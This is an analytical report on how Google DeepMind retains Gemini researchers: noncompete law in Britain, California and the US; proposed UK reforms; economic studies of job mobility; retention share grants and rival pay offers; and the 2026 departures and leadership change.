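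The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) states that courts are likely to accept clauses of more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. In a survey for the previous government, businesses most often used six-month clauses, followed by 12-month ones. This supports Google's claim that its terms match market standards, at least on length. A six-month clause would probably survive a challenge if the researcher knew Gemini's plans well. A 12-month clause looks defensible for a few senior people but doubtful for the rest. Paying the researcher's salary during the restriction would reduce the hardship a judge has to consider, but would not by itself make an excessive restriction reasonable.

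Few of these disputes reach a final judgment. Tillman's six-month restriction ended two years before the Supreme Court ruled, so the outcome usually depends on whether a judge grants a temporary order in the first few weeks. Macfarlanes' *Shorter, smarter or scrapped* notes that the employer generally has to apply for that order, that the proceedings are expensive and that they quickly become less useful if delayed. The Department for Business and Trade is more worried about employees, who may obey even a void clause because the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs. Around half the respondents in a YouGov survey thought their employer would be likely to enforce a noncompete clause.

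Both accounts can be true, but legal fees that are trivial for Google could take a large part of a researcher's savings. A rival such as Anthropic could offer to pay the researcher's fees, but a new startup probably couldn't, which gives it another reason to hire someone else.

### California's ban

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, a rule that dates from 1872, voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused an accounting firm's request to allow narrow restraints that left a former employee free to work in most of the market. A California judge ruling on a noncompete would therefore not need to decide how long an employee's knowledge of Gemini stays valuable.

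Two more laws took effect on 1 January 2024. Senate Bill 699 makes a void noncompete unenforceable regardless of where or when it was signed. An employer that tries to enforce one breaks the law, and the employee can sue for damages and legal fees. Assembly Bill 1076 makes it unlawful to include a void noncompete in an employment contract. It also gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell affected staff, including many who had already left, that their noncompetes were void.

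Employers in California can still sue over stolen trade secrets. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving for a company that Uber later bought. Uber settled the following year for shares worth about $245 million. But such a case requires evidence that someone took or used a secret. California courts won't block a new job merely because the employee will inevitably draw on what she remembers, and a Gemini researcher could take much of what she knows to a new employer without copying any files.

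### A London contract and a Californian rival

If a DeepMind researcher in London joins the London office of a Californian company, English law applies as usual. The case is more difficult when a researcher signs her contract in London and then moves to San Francisco to work for a rival.

Senate Bill 699 seems to cover her case, because it applies to contracts signed outside California. But California can't control which law an English court applies. An English court would probably apply the English law of her contract, and it could order her not to start the job. If she ignored the order, she would risk a fine, the loss of assets in Britain or even prison, which matters to anyone who owns a home there or hopes to go back. A Californian court would be unlikely to help Google enforce the order and might declare the noncompete void, so she could be legally free to work in California while in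 contempt of court in England.

An American case shows that California's law against noncompetes has limited force elsewhere. Michael Hermalyn left DraftKings, a betting company based in Massachusetts, for its rival Fanatics in 2024 and moved to California. A federal appeals court applied Massachusetts law to his one-year noncompete and refused to exempt California from the order enforcing it. English judges have even less reason to defer to California than judges in other US states. There appears to be no public ruling on a DeepMind researcher who moved to California while bound by a noncompete.

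A safer plan would be to transfer to Google's offices in Mountain View and then resign from there. According to TechSpot, some DeepMind employees have considered moving to places such as California because noncompetes are unenforceable there. Google would have to approve the transfer, and a work visa may tie the researcher to Google for a time. She would also have to make sure her British restrictions ended when she moved. Google has made this easier for some of its most important people by bringing Gemini's leaders together in Mountain View, where it can't use noncompetes to keep them.

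### The federal ban that never took effect

The United States has no nationwide ban on noncompetes, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices unfair competition, tried to impose one. On 23 April 2024 its commissioners voted three to two for a rule that would have outlawed nearly all new noncompetes and voided most existing ones, except those of senior executives. The rule was due to take effect on 4 September.

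Ryan, a Texas tax firm, sued over the FTC's rule banning noncompetes, and business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce joined the case. On 20 August 2024 Judge Ada Brown set the rule aside nationwide. She held that Congress had not given the FTC the power to make it, and that the agency had not justified such a broad ban. The FTC appealed but, by then under President Trump's appointees, dropped the appeal in September 2025. It opened a public inquiry into noncompetes the same month and can still take action against individual employers.

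State law decides whether most American noncompetes are valid. California, North Dakota and Oklahoma have long banned them, while most other states enforce those they find reasonable. In 2025 Florida, by contrast, allowed restrictions of up to four years for some highly paid staff. The FTC's federal rule would not have banned most garden leave, because the FTC did not count an arrangement as a noncompete if the worker stayed employed on the same pay.

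### British proposals and the promise of October 2026

British governments have changed their minds about noncompetes several times. In 2016 ministers concluded that restrictions on former employees were "a valuable and necessary tool", according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*. They opened a consultation in December 2020, and in May 2023 announced a legal limit of three months. Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) notes that the government rejected both a full ban and a requirement to pay former employees during the restriction, and had not introduced the limit by the July 2024 general election.

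The Labour government reopened the question in November 2025 with the Department for Business and Trade's working paper. About five million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, according to the paper, and it mentions AI among the sectors where the government hears that these clauses hold back competition. Its main options would affect DeepMind very differently:

| Option | A DeepMind researcher with a 12-month clause |
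|---|---|
| Three-month limit for everyone | Three months at most |
| Three months at large companies, six at small ones | Three months at most, because Google is large |
| Complete ban | No noncompete |
| Ban below a salary threshold | No change if she earns more than the threshold |
| Ban below a threshold, three-month limit above it | Three months at most if she earns more, otherwise none |

The paper considers a threshold of £125,140, and many senior AI researchers earn at least that much. A ban that covered only lower earners would therefore let DeepMind keep restricting the people it most wants to retain. Under any of the limits on length, Google would still have to show that the shorter restriction was reasonable. Mishcon de Reya's *Non-compete reform back on the table* points out that the main options do not include compulsory pay during a noncompete, which France, Germany and Italy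 require. When DeepMind pays people during a noncompete, it does more than British law requires.

The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, replied in February 2026 with a paper that has the same title as the document it answers, *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*. The regulator supports a ban for lower earners and a time limit for everyone else. It does not support a complete ban, partly because well-paid staff can bargain better and can afford to wait a few months. But it also cites a 2022 government survey in which 90% of employees who knew about their noncompete before signing did not negotiate over it. Even some researchers with several job offers probably sign without negotiating.

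In September 2026 Inherent Labs, an AI company whose founders had worked at Google DeepMind, published an open letter from 20 founders against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026). Some British founders and investors think California's ban on noncompetes puts them at a disadvantage.

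On 9 October Andy Burnham, the prime minister, promised a law so that noncompetes would no longer be "a barrier to hiring for our most promising startups". *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) quotes the speech and notes that Burnham gave neither a timetable nor the law's scope. *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) said the same day that the government clearly intended to do something, but that it was not yet clear what. The autumn Budget did little to clarify matters for employers, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

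Burnham's wording is consistent with a law that would barely affect Google's main rivals. If Parliament lifted noncompetes only for people joining or founding small companies, a DeepMind researcher could go to a London startup at once but might still have to wait before joining Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI were startups a few years ago, but it is debatable whether they still count.

Employers could also respond by lengthening notice periods and putting people on garden leave. Lawyers who spoke to Ward-Brennan (2026) for *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* already had such alternatives ready. Andrew Czechowski of the law firm Simkins expects the same in City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour's non-compete shake-up*, but warns that paying for six or 12 months of leave would be costly. Google is one of the few employers for which that cost hardly matters. If it replaced a 12-month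 noncompete with 12 months' notice, a researcher would be sure of her salary but could not start her new job any sooner. English courts can also refuse to enforce excessive garden leave, and Burnham has said he wants to curb long notice periods too. The new law would change more for DeepMind's staff if it covered notice periods as well as noncompetes.

### Studies of mobility, pay and new companies

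Most research on noncompetes is American, because US states have changed their laws at different times and economists can compare the workers affected with similar workers elsewhere. A particularly useful case is Michigan, which reformed its competition law in 1985 and, apparently by accident, repealed its ban on noncompetes. Since nobody had lobbied for the repeal, other events in the state are less likely to explain what followed.

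*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) examines how Michigan's repeal of its ban on noncompetes affected inventors' job changes. It uses US patent records, which list both the inventor and the company that owns the patent, and counts a move when the same person appears with a new company. After the repeal, inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in other states that did not enforce noncompetes. The effect was stronger for people who specialized in narrow technical fields, as many Gemini researchers do. The method misses anyone who moved but didn't patent at both companies.

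Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022), which used records that match workers to their employers, found that the ban raised these workers' mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. The mobility figure is a relative change, so if 100 out of 1,000 engineers changed jobs in a normal year, about 111 would do so under the ban. Another American study, cited by the Department for Business and Trade, found that stronger enforcement of noncompetes lowered earnings by up to 4%.

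An effect of this size suggests that noncompetes slow people down but fall far short of stopping them, which is consistent with the steady flow of researchers from DeepMind to its competitors. But Hawaii has no AI laboratories on the scale of Google's, and an average for all technology workers may not apply to a few hundred people whom rivals are extremely eager to hire. A noncompete might hardly delay someone with a very large offer, or it might delay her more than most people because Google has more reason to enforce it.

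In *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Jessica Jeffers combined employment histories with changes in how strictly US states enforced noncompetes. She found that stricter enforcement led to fewer departures, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs, and to fewer new companies in the affected sectors. It also led established knowledge-intensive companies to invest more.

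### The case for protecting employers

The increase in investment that Jeffers found is what employers predict. A laboratory that spends a year and a great deal of computing power learning how to train a model benefits less if a researcher can take the lessons to a rival the next day. It might then spend less on experiments or show the results to fewer of its own staff. The Department for Business and Trade lists tighter control of information inside companies as one likely response to a ban on noncompetes. That would hurt a laboratory, since researchers often solve problems by reading about one another's failures.

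There is also evidence that enforcing noncompetes encourages training. *Consider This* (Starr, 2019) compared occupations that often use noncompetes with those that rarely do, across states with stricter and looser enforcement. Moving from no enforcement to an average level was associated with a 14% increase in training, mostly paid for by employers to improve workers' skills or teach new ones. In Britain, the competition regulator found only slightly more formal on-the-job training among people with noncompetes and no increase in other kinds. AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments, which Google needs them to do anyway, so the training argument seems weaker for DeepMind than the argument about protecting secrets.

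California is the best-known counterexample. The Competition and Markets Authority cites Gilson (1999), who argued that the state's ban on noncompetes helped Silicon Valley overtake the cluster of technology companies along Route 128 in Massachusetts, because engineers could take ideas from one company to another. Silicon Valley also had Stanford University, plenty of investors and luck, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law. But California does show that companies will invest enormous sums without noncompetes, since OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI research are there.

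The American findings apply only partly to DeepMind, because they come mostly from clauses under which the employer pays nothing after the employee leaves, and none of these studies measured paid leave separately. The results on pay are the least likely to carry over. A worker may turn down a better job because she can't afford to go unpaid until the noncompete ends, but a researcher on full salary loses much less by waiting.

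The findings on new companies probably apply better. A startup that can't wait for a new hire loses her whether or not Google pays her in the meantime. A founder on garden leave still has an income, but she generally isn't allowed to start building a competing business until the leave ends.

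## Retention pay and rival offers

Google can't use noncompetes to keep its Californian researchers, so it has to persuade them to stay, and pay is probably the incentive it can change fastest. Since about the start of 2024, it has repeatedly given some of its AI researchers extra shares outside the normal pay cycle. Almost all the reported amounts come from anonymous sources, and Google has not published the terms of any grant.

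### OpenAI's offers and Google's special shares

Rivals were bidding for Google's researchers long before ChatGPT. In 2015 OpenAI hired Ilya Sutskever from Google Brain with an offer of nearly $2 million, according to Fortune (2024). By late 2023 OpenAI was promising some researchers $5 million to $10 million a year, mostly in shares, The Information reported.

OpenAI was then arranging a sale of employees' shares that would raise its valuation from $27 billion to more than $80 billion. According to The Information, its recruiters told Google staff that they would receive shares at the old valuation if they joined before the sale closed. A researcher who accepted $3 million of shares at that valuation would have held almost $9 million on paper after the sale. The recruiters also claimed that researchers would get more computing power at OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted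 that Google had better access to chips, though OpenAI could still have had more per researcher.

Google responded with stock grants of its own. The Information reported on 16 January 2024, according to Benzinga's *Google's Defense Against OpenAI Talent Grab* (2024), that select DeepMind researchers had received large grants of restricted stock, which employees can't sell until it vests. The grants were worth up to millions of dollars per person. One source said the laboratory's leaders were increasingly using a little-known pay program to compete with OpenAI. Google was cutting jobs elsewhere at the time. Ben's Bites' *Google takes on OpenAI's high pay offers for AI talent*, a summary of the report, adds that the recipients worked on Gemini and that their shares vested in one year instead of the usual four.

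### Brin's phone call

Two months later, The Information reported that Sergey Brin had phoned an employee who was thinking of leaving for OpenAI. The call, extra pay and other promises persuaded the employee to stay, according to Business Insider's summary of the report, *Sergey Brin personally called a Google employee* (2024). The story is second-hand, from an AI researcher who described the employee as a friend. Neither Brin nor Google immediately responded to Business Insider. CTech also describes the call, but its account relies on the same report and isn't independent confirmation.

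No account gives the amount or explains the promises. The promises may have concerned computing power, which Brin could influence and which researchers often want as much as money. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, said a senior researcher at Meta had told him to come back when he had 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Brin's attention did not always persuade researchers. When the researcher Noam Brown was looking for a job in 2023, he had lunch with Brin and played poker at Altman's home. Brown told Reuters, for a May 2025 report carried by Gulf Times, that he chose OpenAI because it would commit people and chips to the work he cared about, though it was not his best offer financially. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was also recruiting personally and reportedly emailed researchers at DeepMind.

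### Meta's offers in 2025

In the same Reuters report, anonymous sources said DeepMind had offered top researchers packages worth $20 million a year, the largest figure any source has given for Google's pay for AI researchers. The laboratory had also granted shares outside the normal cycle and shortened the vesting of some packages from four years to three. Google declined to comment. Top engineers at big technology companies earned an average of about $542,000 a year in salary and shares, so $20 million was roughly 37 times as much.

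Reuters' sources said OpenAI had also offered a few top researchers $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in additional equity to stay rather than join Sutskever's new company, SSI. Some had to stay only one more year to receive the whole bonus.

Google was already paying very large sums when Meta began its recruiting drive that summer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. He was describing a competitor that was hiring his employees, and he may have wanted anyone who accepted to look greedy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) instead reported that Meta's offers could exceed $100 million in total compensation for the first year, and cited WIRED's figure of up to $300 million over four years. A signing bonus is usually paid soon after someone joins, while total compensation includes shares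 that may depend on staying or on the company's performance.

Ruoming Pang, a manager at Apple, accepted a reported $200 million package from Meta, according to Entrepreneur. *Tech talent wooed with huge pay packages* (Isaac, Tan and Metz, 2025) reports that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently helped found a startup, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta. He joined after the company raised its offer.

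The largest and most disputed figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. A Meta spokesman called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). None of these contracts is public, so even the packages that people accepted are known only from press reports.

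Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that Microsoft and Meta were recruiting aggressively with "cash-heavy" offers, but there seems to be no reliable figure for what Microsoft paid anyone it hired from the lab.

Hassabis said Meta's spending was rational for a company that was behind, according to Wccftech. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had raised pay for some staff while Meta was making these offers, but gave no amounts. In July 2025 Pichai told financial analysts that Google's figures for retention and new hires were both "healthy" (Business Today, 2025), but he did not disclose them. Google also spent $2.4 billion that month to hire the leaders of Windsurf, an AI programming company, according to Semafor's *Google again bets on AI with $2B hiring spree* (2025). In 2024 Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion for the Character.AI deal that brought back Noam Shazeer.

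Google also changed its ordinary annual pay. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that future bonuses and share awards would favor employees with the best performance ratings. Google intended to keep its total spending the same, so raising some awards meant lowering others. The special grants to AI researchers were in addition to this annual pay.

The special grants continued into 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large packages with shares that vested quickly enough to sell, sometimes within months. In August, the engineer who spoke to Nolan described big retention and equity bonuses for some staff. A Google spokesperson replied that people regularly moved between technology companies and that Google focused on attracting those who shared DeepMind's mission.

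### How unvested shares hold people

Suppose a Gemini researcher has $6 million of unvested Alphabet shares that vest at $2 million a year. She would forfeit $6 million by leaving now but only $2 million by leaving in two years, unless Google grants her more shares in the meantime.

A rival can buy her out by giving her $6 million in cash or in its own shares when she joins. It usually makes her earn the cash or shares over time, to discourage her from soon leaving for a third company. Her unvested Google shares make her more expensive to hire but don't prevent her from leaving. They deter a small startup more than they deter Meta, which can easily afford the $6 million.

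A rising share price gives researchers more reason to stay, even without a new grant. In its accounts for the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet (2026) reports selling new class A shares in June at about $355 each, roughly twice the market price a year earlier. A researcher's unvested shares granted in mid-2025 had roughly doubled in value, so a rival needed to offer about twice as much to replace them. But her vested shares were worth more too, which made it easier for her to take a risk elsewhere.

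Faster vesting makes a grant more attractive, but it lets employees leave sooner without losing shares. A researcher with $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years still has $2 million to lose after two years. If all the shares vest after one year, she has none left to lose in the second, and Google has to make another grant or hope that she stays. This may be one reason reports of special pay have appeared every year since 2024.

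Kahn calls the special awards stock options, but The Information described them as restricted stock. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worthless if the market price stays below that, whereas restricted stock keeps some value even if the price falls. Alphabet's accounts list restricted stock units but no options among the awards that could add to its share count, so Kahn was probably using the term loosely.

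### The cost of matching an offer

Suppose 20 researchers on a team each earn $5 million a year and a rival offers one of them $15 million. Google can match the offer for an extra $10 million a year. But if the other 19 find out and each needs a $2 million raise to stay content, the cost of keeping one person rises to $48 million a year.

Researchers are quite likely to find out what their colleagues are offered. Reuters' sources estimated the number of elite AI researchers at anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that the labs all hire from the same small pool. One company's offers can therefore raise pay at companies that lose nobody. During Meta's hiring drive, OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that executives were "recalibrating" their pay, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

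Letting the researcher go is also risky, because one major departure can lead to others, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) points out. If two of her colleagues follow her, paying the $48 million may have been cheaper than losing all three.

Google can save money by giving grants only to the people it most fears losing. But this favors employees who look for other jobs over equally good colleagues who don't. Nando de Freitas had already said that some DeepMind managers told staff to get an outside offer if they wanted a promotion. Selective grants could also encourage staff to seek outside offers, and people who interview only to get a raise sometimes take the job.

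No public account describes open resentment at DeepMind over these grants, but an experiment at the University of California suggests it is likely. Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez (2012) told a random group of the university's employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Those who earned less than the typical person in their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more became no happier. University staff differ a lot from millionaire researchers, who may see a smaller grant more as a judgment of their work than as a loss of income.

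### Alphabet shares and pre-IPO equity

Alphabet's shares are easy to value and sell, but those of an unlisted laboratory may rise far more. In a hypothetical case, a researcher can choose between $8 million of Alphabet shares and $8 million of shares in such a laboratory, valued at $100 billion. Both grants vest over four years, and she sells nothing before the end. Over those years the laboratory raises money by issuing 25% more shares, so each existing share represents 80% as much of the company as before.

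| Outcome after four years | Alphabet's share price | Value of her Alphabet shares | Laboratory's valuation | Value of her laboratory shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Down 25% | $6 million | $25 billion | $1.6 million |
| Middle | Up 50% | $12 million | $200 billion | $12.8 million |
| High | Up 100% | $16 million | $1 trillion | $64 million |

The two grants are worth about the same in the middle case. Alphabet's is worth much more in the low case, and the laboratory's is worth four times as much in the high case. If she expects $12 million from Alphabet and thinks the laboratory's low and middle outcomes are equally likely, the laboratory's grant has the higher average value when she puts the chance of the high outcome above about 8%.

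Alphabet is already too large to offer the same possible gain. At the price of its June share sale, it was worth about $4.3 trillion. Ten times that would exceed the annual output of the US economy, whereas the laboratory could grow tenfold and still be worth less than a quarter of Alphabet. Even if Alphabet's share price doubled, Google would have to grant the researcher $32 million of shares instead of $8 million for her to end up with $64 million, and it would owe her all those shares even if the laboratory failed. Alphabet's Waymo can offer staff a stake in its growth because it has outside investors and its own valuation, but Gemini is part of Google and has no separate shares.

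The high outcome is plausible. OpenAI's valuation rose more than 18-fold, from the $27 billion its recruiters quoted in late 2023 to $500 billion in October 2025, although the gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares. OpenAI also set aside 10% of the company for future employee stock grants, according to The Standard's *OpenAI earmarks US$50 billion for employee stock grant pool*, a Reuters story citing The Information. TechSpot puts OpenAI's average share-based pay at about $1.5 million per employee, seven times Google's inflation-adjusted figure for 2003, the year before Google went public.

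Judging pre-IPO equity by OpenAI and Anthropic alone overstates its likely value, because most startups do far worse. Fortune notes that researchers may regard shares in younger laboratories as riskier than Google's. Employees who join late also stand to gain less, because they receive shares at the latest valuation. Once a laboratory goes public, new employees receive shares at the market price, as they do at Google, and can no longer hope for a jump in value at the listing.

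### Employee shares in Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet doesn't disclose how much it spends to retain Gemini staff. Its accounts cover the whole company, and a large pay item may have nothing to do with AI models. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, it recorded a $2.1 billion employee compensation charge for Waymo.

To calculate earnings per share, Alphabet estimates how many shares its unvested awards would add to the total. Its 2026 accounts put this estimate at 142 million for the second quarter, up from 76 million a year earlier, which looks like evidence of much larger grants.

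But this number can rise even if the company grants nothing new. The accounting method treats the part of the awards' cost that Alphabet has not yet recorded as money spent buying back shares at the market price. Suppose employees hold 100 unvested shares granted at $175 each, and half of the cost, $8,750, is still unrecorded. At a market price of $175, that money buys back 50 shares, so the awards add the other 50. At $350, it buys back only 25, so the same awards add 75. Doubling the share price therefore raises the number by half. Alphabet's estimate rose by 87%, so larger grants may also have contributed, but the estimate doesn't show who received them.

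In June 2026 Alphabet also set up a program to sell up to $40 billion of new shares, mainly to pay taxes on employee share grants. Employees owe income tax when their shares vest, and companies often withhold some of the shares and pay the tax in cash. Alphabet had sold no shares under the program by the end of June. The $40 billion limit applies to the whole company and is large partly because the share price is high.

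### Whether the pay worked

Google can count how many researchers stay after a grant, but many of them would have stayed anyway. Suppose it gives $4 million each to 100 people, 20 of whom would otherwise leave. If 12 still leave, 88 have stayed, but the grants changed the decisions of only eight people, at a cost of $50 million each. That might still be a good deal for Google, which paid $2.4 billion for Windsurf's leaders and a license to their technology.

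Comparing people who received grants with those who didn't also would not show whether the grants help retain staff. Google presumably makes grants to those with the best outside offers, and these recipients could leave more often than their colleagues even if the grants persuade many of them to stay.

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind as a whole hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two, according to Zeki Data figures reported by Nolan. DeepMind did not respond to her request for comment. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

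These ratios depend on hiring as much as on retention. If a lab of 1,000 people hires 120 and loses 10, its ratio is 12 to 1. If it then hires only 20 and again loses 10, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, although it has kept its staff just as well. Anthropic's ratio is high partly because it has been growing by about 152% a year, compared with 27% for DeepMind.

Zeki also found what it called a net loss of expertise in large language models and in systems that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left over that period, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. It may still have lost more experienced people than it gained, since the percentages don't measure experience.

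Meta made some of the largest reported offers of 2025, yet its ratio was well below those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Money alone doesn't seem to win the competition for staff, and many of the people involved already have plenty. One early OpenAI employee who turned down Zuckerberg told The Information that colleagues looked at $25 million offers and thought, "Well, after tax it's half that." Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026 despite being a cofounder, and said the role was taking a toll on her health.

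Kahn guesses that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, who left DeepMind that June, both held its special share awards. He doubts that they left for money, since both were already very well paid, and he thinks Jumper would have moved only for a better scientific opportunity. If he is right, a larger grant might not have kept either of them. Extra pay also does not relieve burnout if a researcher still has to work 60-hour weeks.

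Hassabis was more positive, saying in June 2026 that DeepMind had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any laboratory and won its "fair share of the top talent" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*). Google also rehires former employees, who made up about 20% of the AI software engineers it hired in 2025, CNBC reported that December. That is a substantial share, but it covers all of Google, and earlier layoffs had left the company with many former employees to rehire.

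## The departures of 2026 and the change of leadership

Three researchers who had shared Gemini's technical leadership left between June and August 2026, as did a Nobel laureate. Google also replaced the head of the laboratory that year. By the start of 2026, Google had been giving some of its AI researchers special share grants for about two years, and its British contracts could make people wait months before joining a rival. The departures suggest that these measures did not work well for keeping Gemini's leaders.

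### From Silver to Discovery Loop

David Silver left first, early in the year. He was one of DeepMind's earliest employees and an expert on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He had led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. Nolan reports that his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, a startup's first major funding. That money belongs to the company, but it lets Silver choose his own research and colleagues. A retention grant could have made him richer, but he would still have been working on Google's priorities.

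Noam Shazeer announced on 18 June that he was going to OpenAI. According to Kahn, he had quit Google once before, frustrated that the company was slow to release LaMDA, an early chatbot he helped build in 2021. He also likely wrote a leaked memo calling Google too bureaucratic and cautious to beat smaller rivals. Google brought him back in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal, and he stayed less than two years.

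John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic the next day, according to *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). He and Hassabis had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold and later moved to Gemini, followed him within days. Anthropic had hired three people who had worked together before, two of whom had recent knowledge of Gemini's coding and pretraining.

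Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday, and Kahn attributes the fall to the news about Shazeer and Jumper. At the company's value that month, 5% was more than $200 billion, enough to pay 1,000 researchers $20 million a year for ten years. Investors probably took the exits as a sign that Gemini was in trouble, since they can't have thought two people were worth that much. Share prices also move for other reasons, but the fall helps to explain why Google would pay so much to avoid such news.

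On 5 August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years. Pichai told staff that Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's early search infrastructure with him, were starting a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. It would use AI to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, noted that the website of the new company, Discovery Loop, listed two founders whom Pichai had not mentioned. They were Quoc Le, a cofounder of Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, who described himself as a co-lead of Gemini. On LinkedIn, Dean described himself as the program's "overall co-technical lead".

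Dean, who had recruited Vinyals to Google 13 years earlier, had now recruited him again. The founders told *Wired* that they had come up with the idea only weeks before, and they had no staff or office yet. Google may have had little time to make them a better offer, if any of them would have considered one.

### Google's stake in Discovery Loop

Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing, according to Pichai's message (Pichai and Hassabis). The two companies will also collaborate on research into systems for machine learning. Cade Metz of *The New York Times*, cited in The Week's *Google* (2026), wrote that Dean was lured away by venture funding and the chance to run his own company, and that he and his colleagues seemed to have left on good terms.

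Investing in Discovery Loop gives Google another way to keep ties with researchers it can't retain. It couldn't enforce noncompetes against people who worked in California, and a bigger grant probably wouldn't have satisfied people who wanted to run a company. Google will profit if Discovery Loop succeeds, and if the company spends some of its funding on Google's cloud, Google will also get back part of its investment as revenue. Google also has a stake in Anthropic, so it gains a little even when a rival that hires its staff does well.

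But a stake in Discovery Loop is a poor substitute for the founders' work on Gemini. They no longer help Google decide day to day which experiments to run, and their startup may want to hire more of their former colleagues. The cloud partnership could also make Google's chip shortage slightly worse, because Gemini can't use the chips that Discovery Loop rents. The size of the investment is undisclosed, so it is unclear whether Google bought influence or mostly goodwill.

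### The reorganization of 5 August

Google announced its change of leadership on the day Dean left. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the laboratory as a senior vice president of Google, and nobody now has the title of chief executive there. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for outside developers.

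Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements and that the two had long discussed a role that would let him concentrate on the future of AGI. Hassabis told staff he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time for the big picture. He also wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Cai cites five sources who likewise said Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year earlier, so the announcement made little difference to who gave most people building Gemini their instructions.

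Hassabis may well have wanted the new role, but that doesn't explain why he took it in August, when the flagship model was late. Cai ties the reorganization to Google's commercial strategy and its wish to have the best model. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to serious underperformance with "a huge reorg" and a new division of computing power. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out at the top. The delays more likely influenced the timing, since Pichai told staff that Google had to speed up its AI work and stay focused on the frontier.

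Most staff learned of the change when it became public. At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu assured them that their daily work would stay the same, but said that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to Cai. One engineer told Nolan that many people were upset about Hassabis and about DeepMind losing some of its separate identity. A Google spokesperson replied that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Both accounts can be true, because Google can move support teams without interfering in research. But Google has reduced DeepMind's independence in stages since buying the company, and staff had reason to expect further steps.

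The engineer who praised Brin for being hands-on told Nolan they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google said he was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. His withdrawal probably mattered more to the scientists, because those with long-term projects could no longer count on a chief executive who shared their priorities. Under him, DeepMind pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, and an earlier Reuters investigation found that he had resisted some projects that could have earned Alphabet money. His allies at Google denied that he had neglected the business.

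### What Zeki Data counted

Famous departures may not be typical, and Zeki Data's figures cover many more people. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Zeki Data compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a general title that several AI laboratories use. It left out managers, executives, interns and people in nontechnical or customer-facing jobs, so some of the best-known people who left that year may not be in the data.

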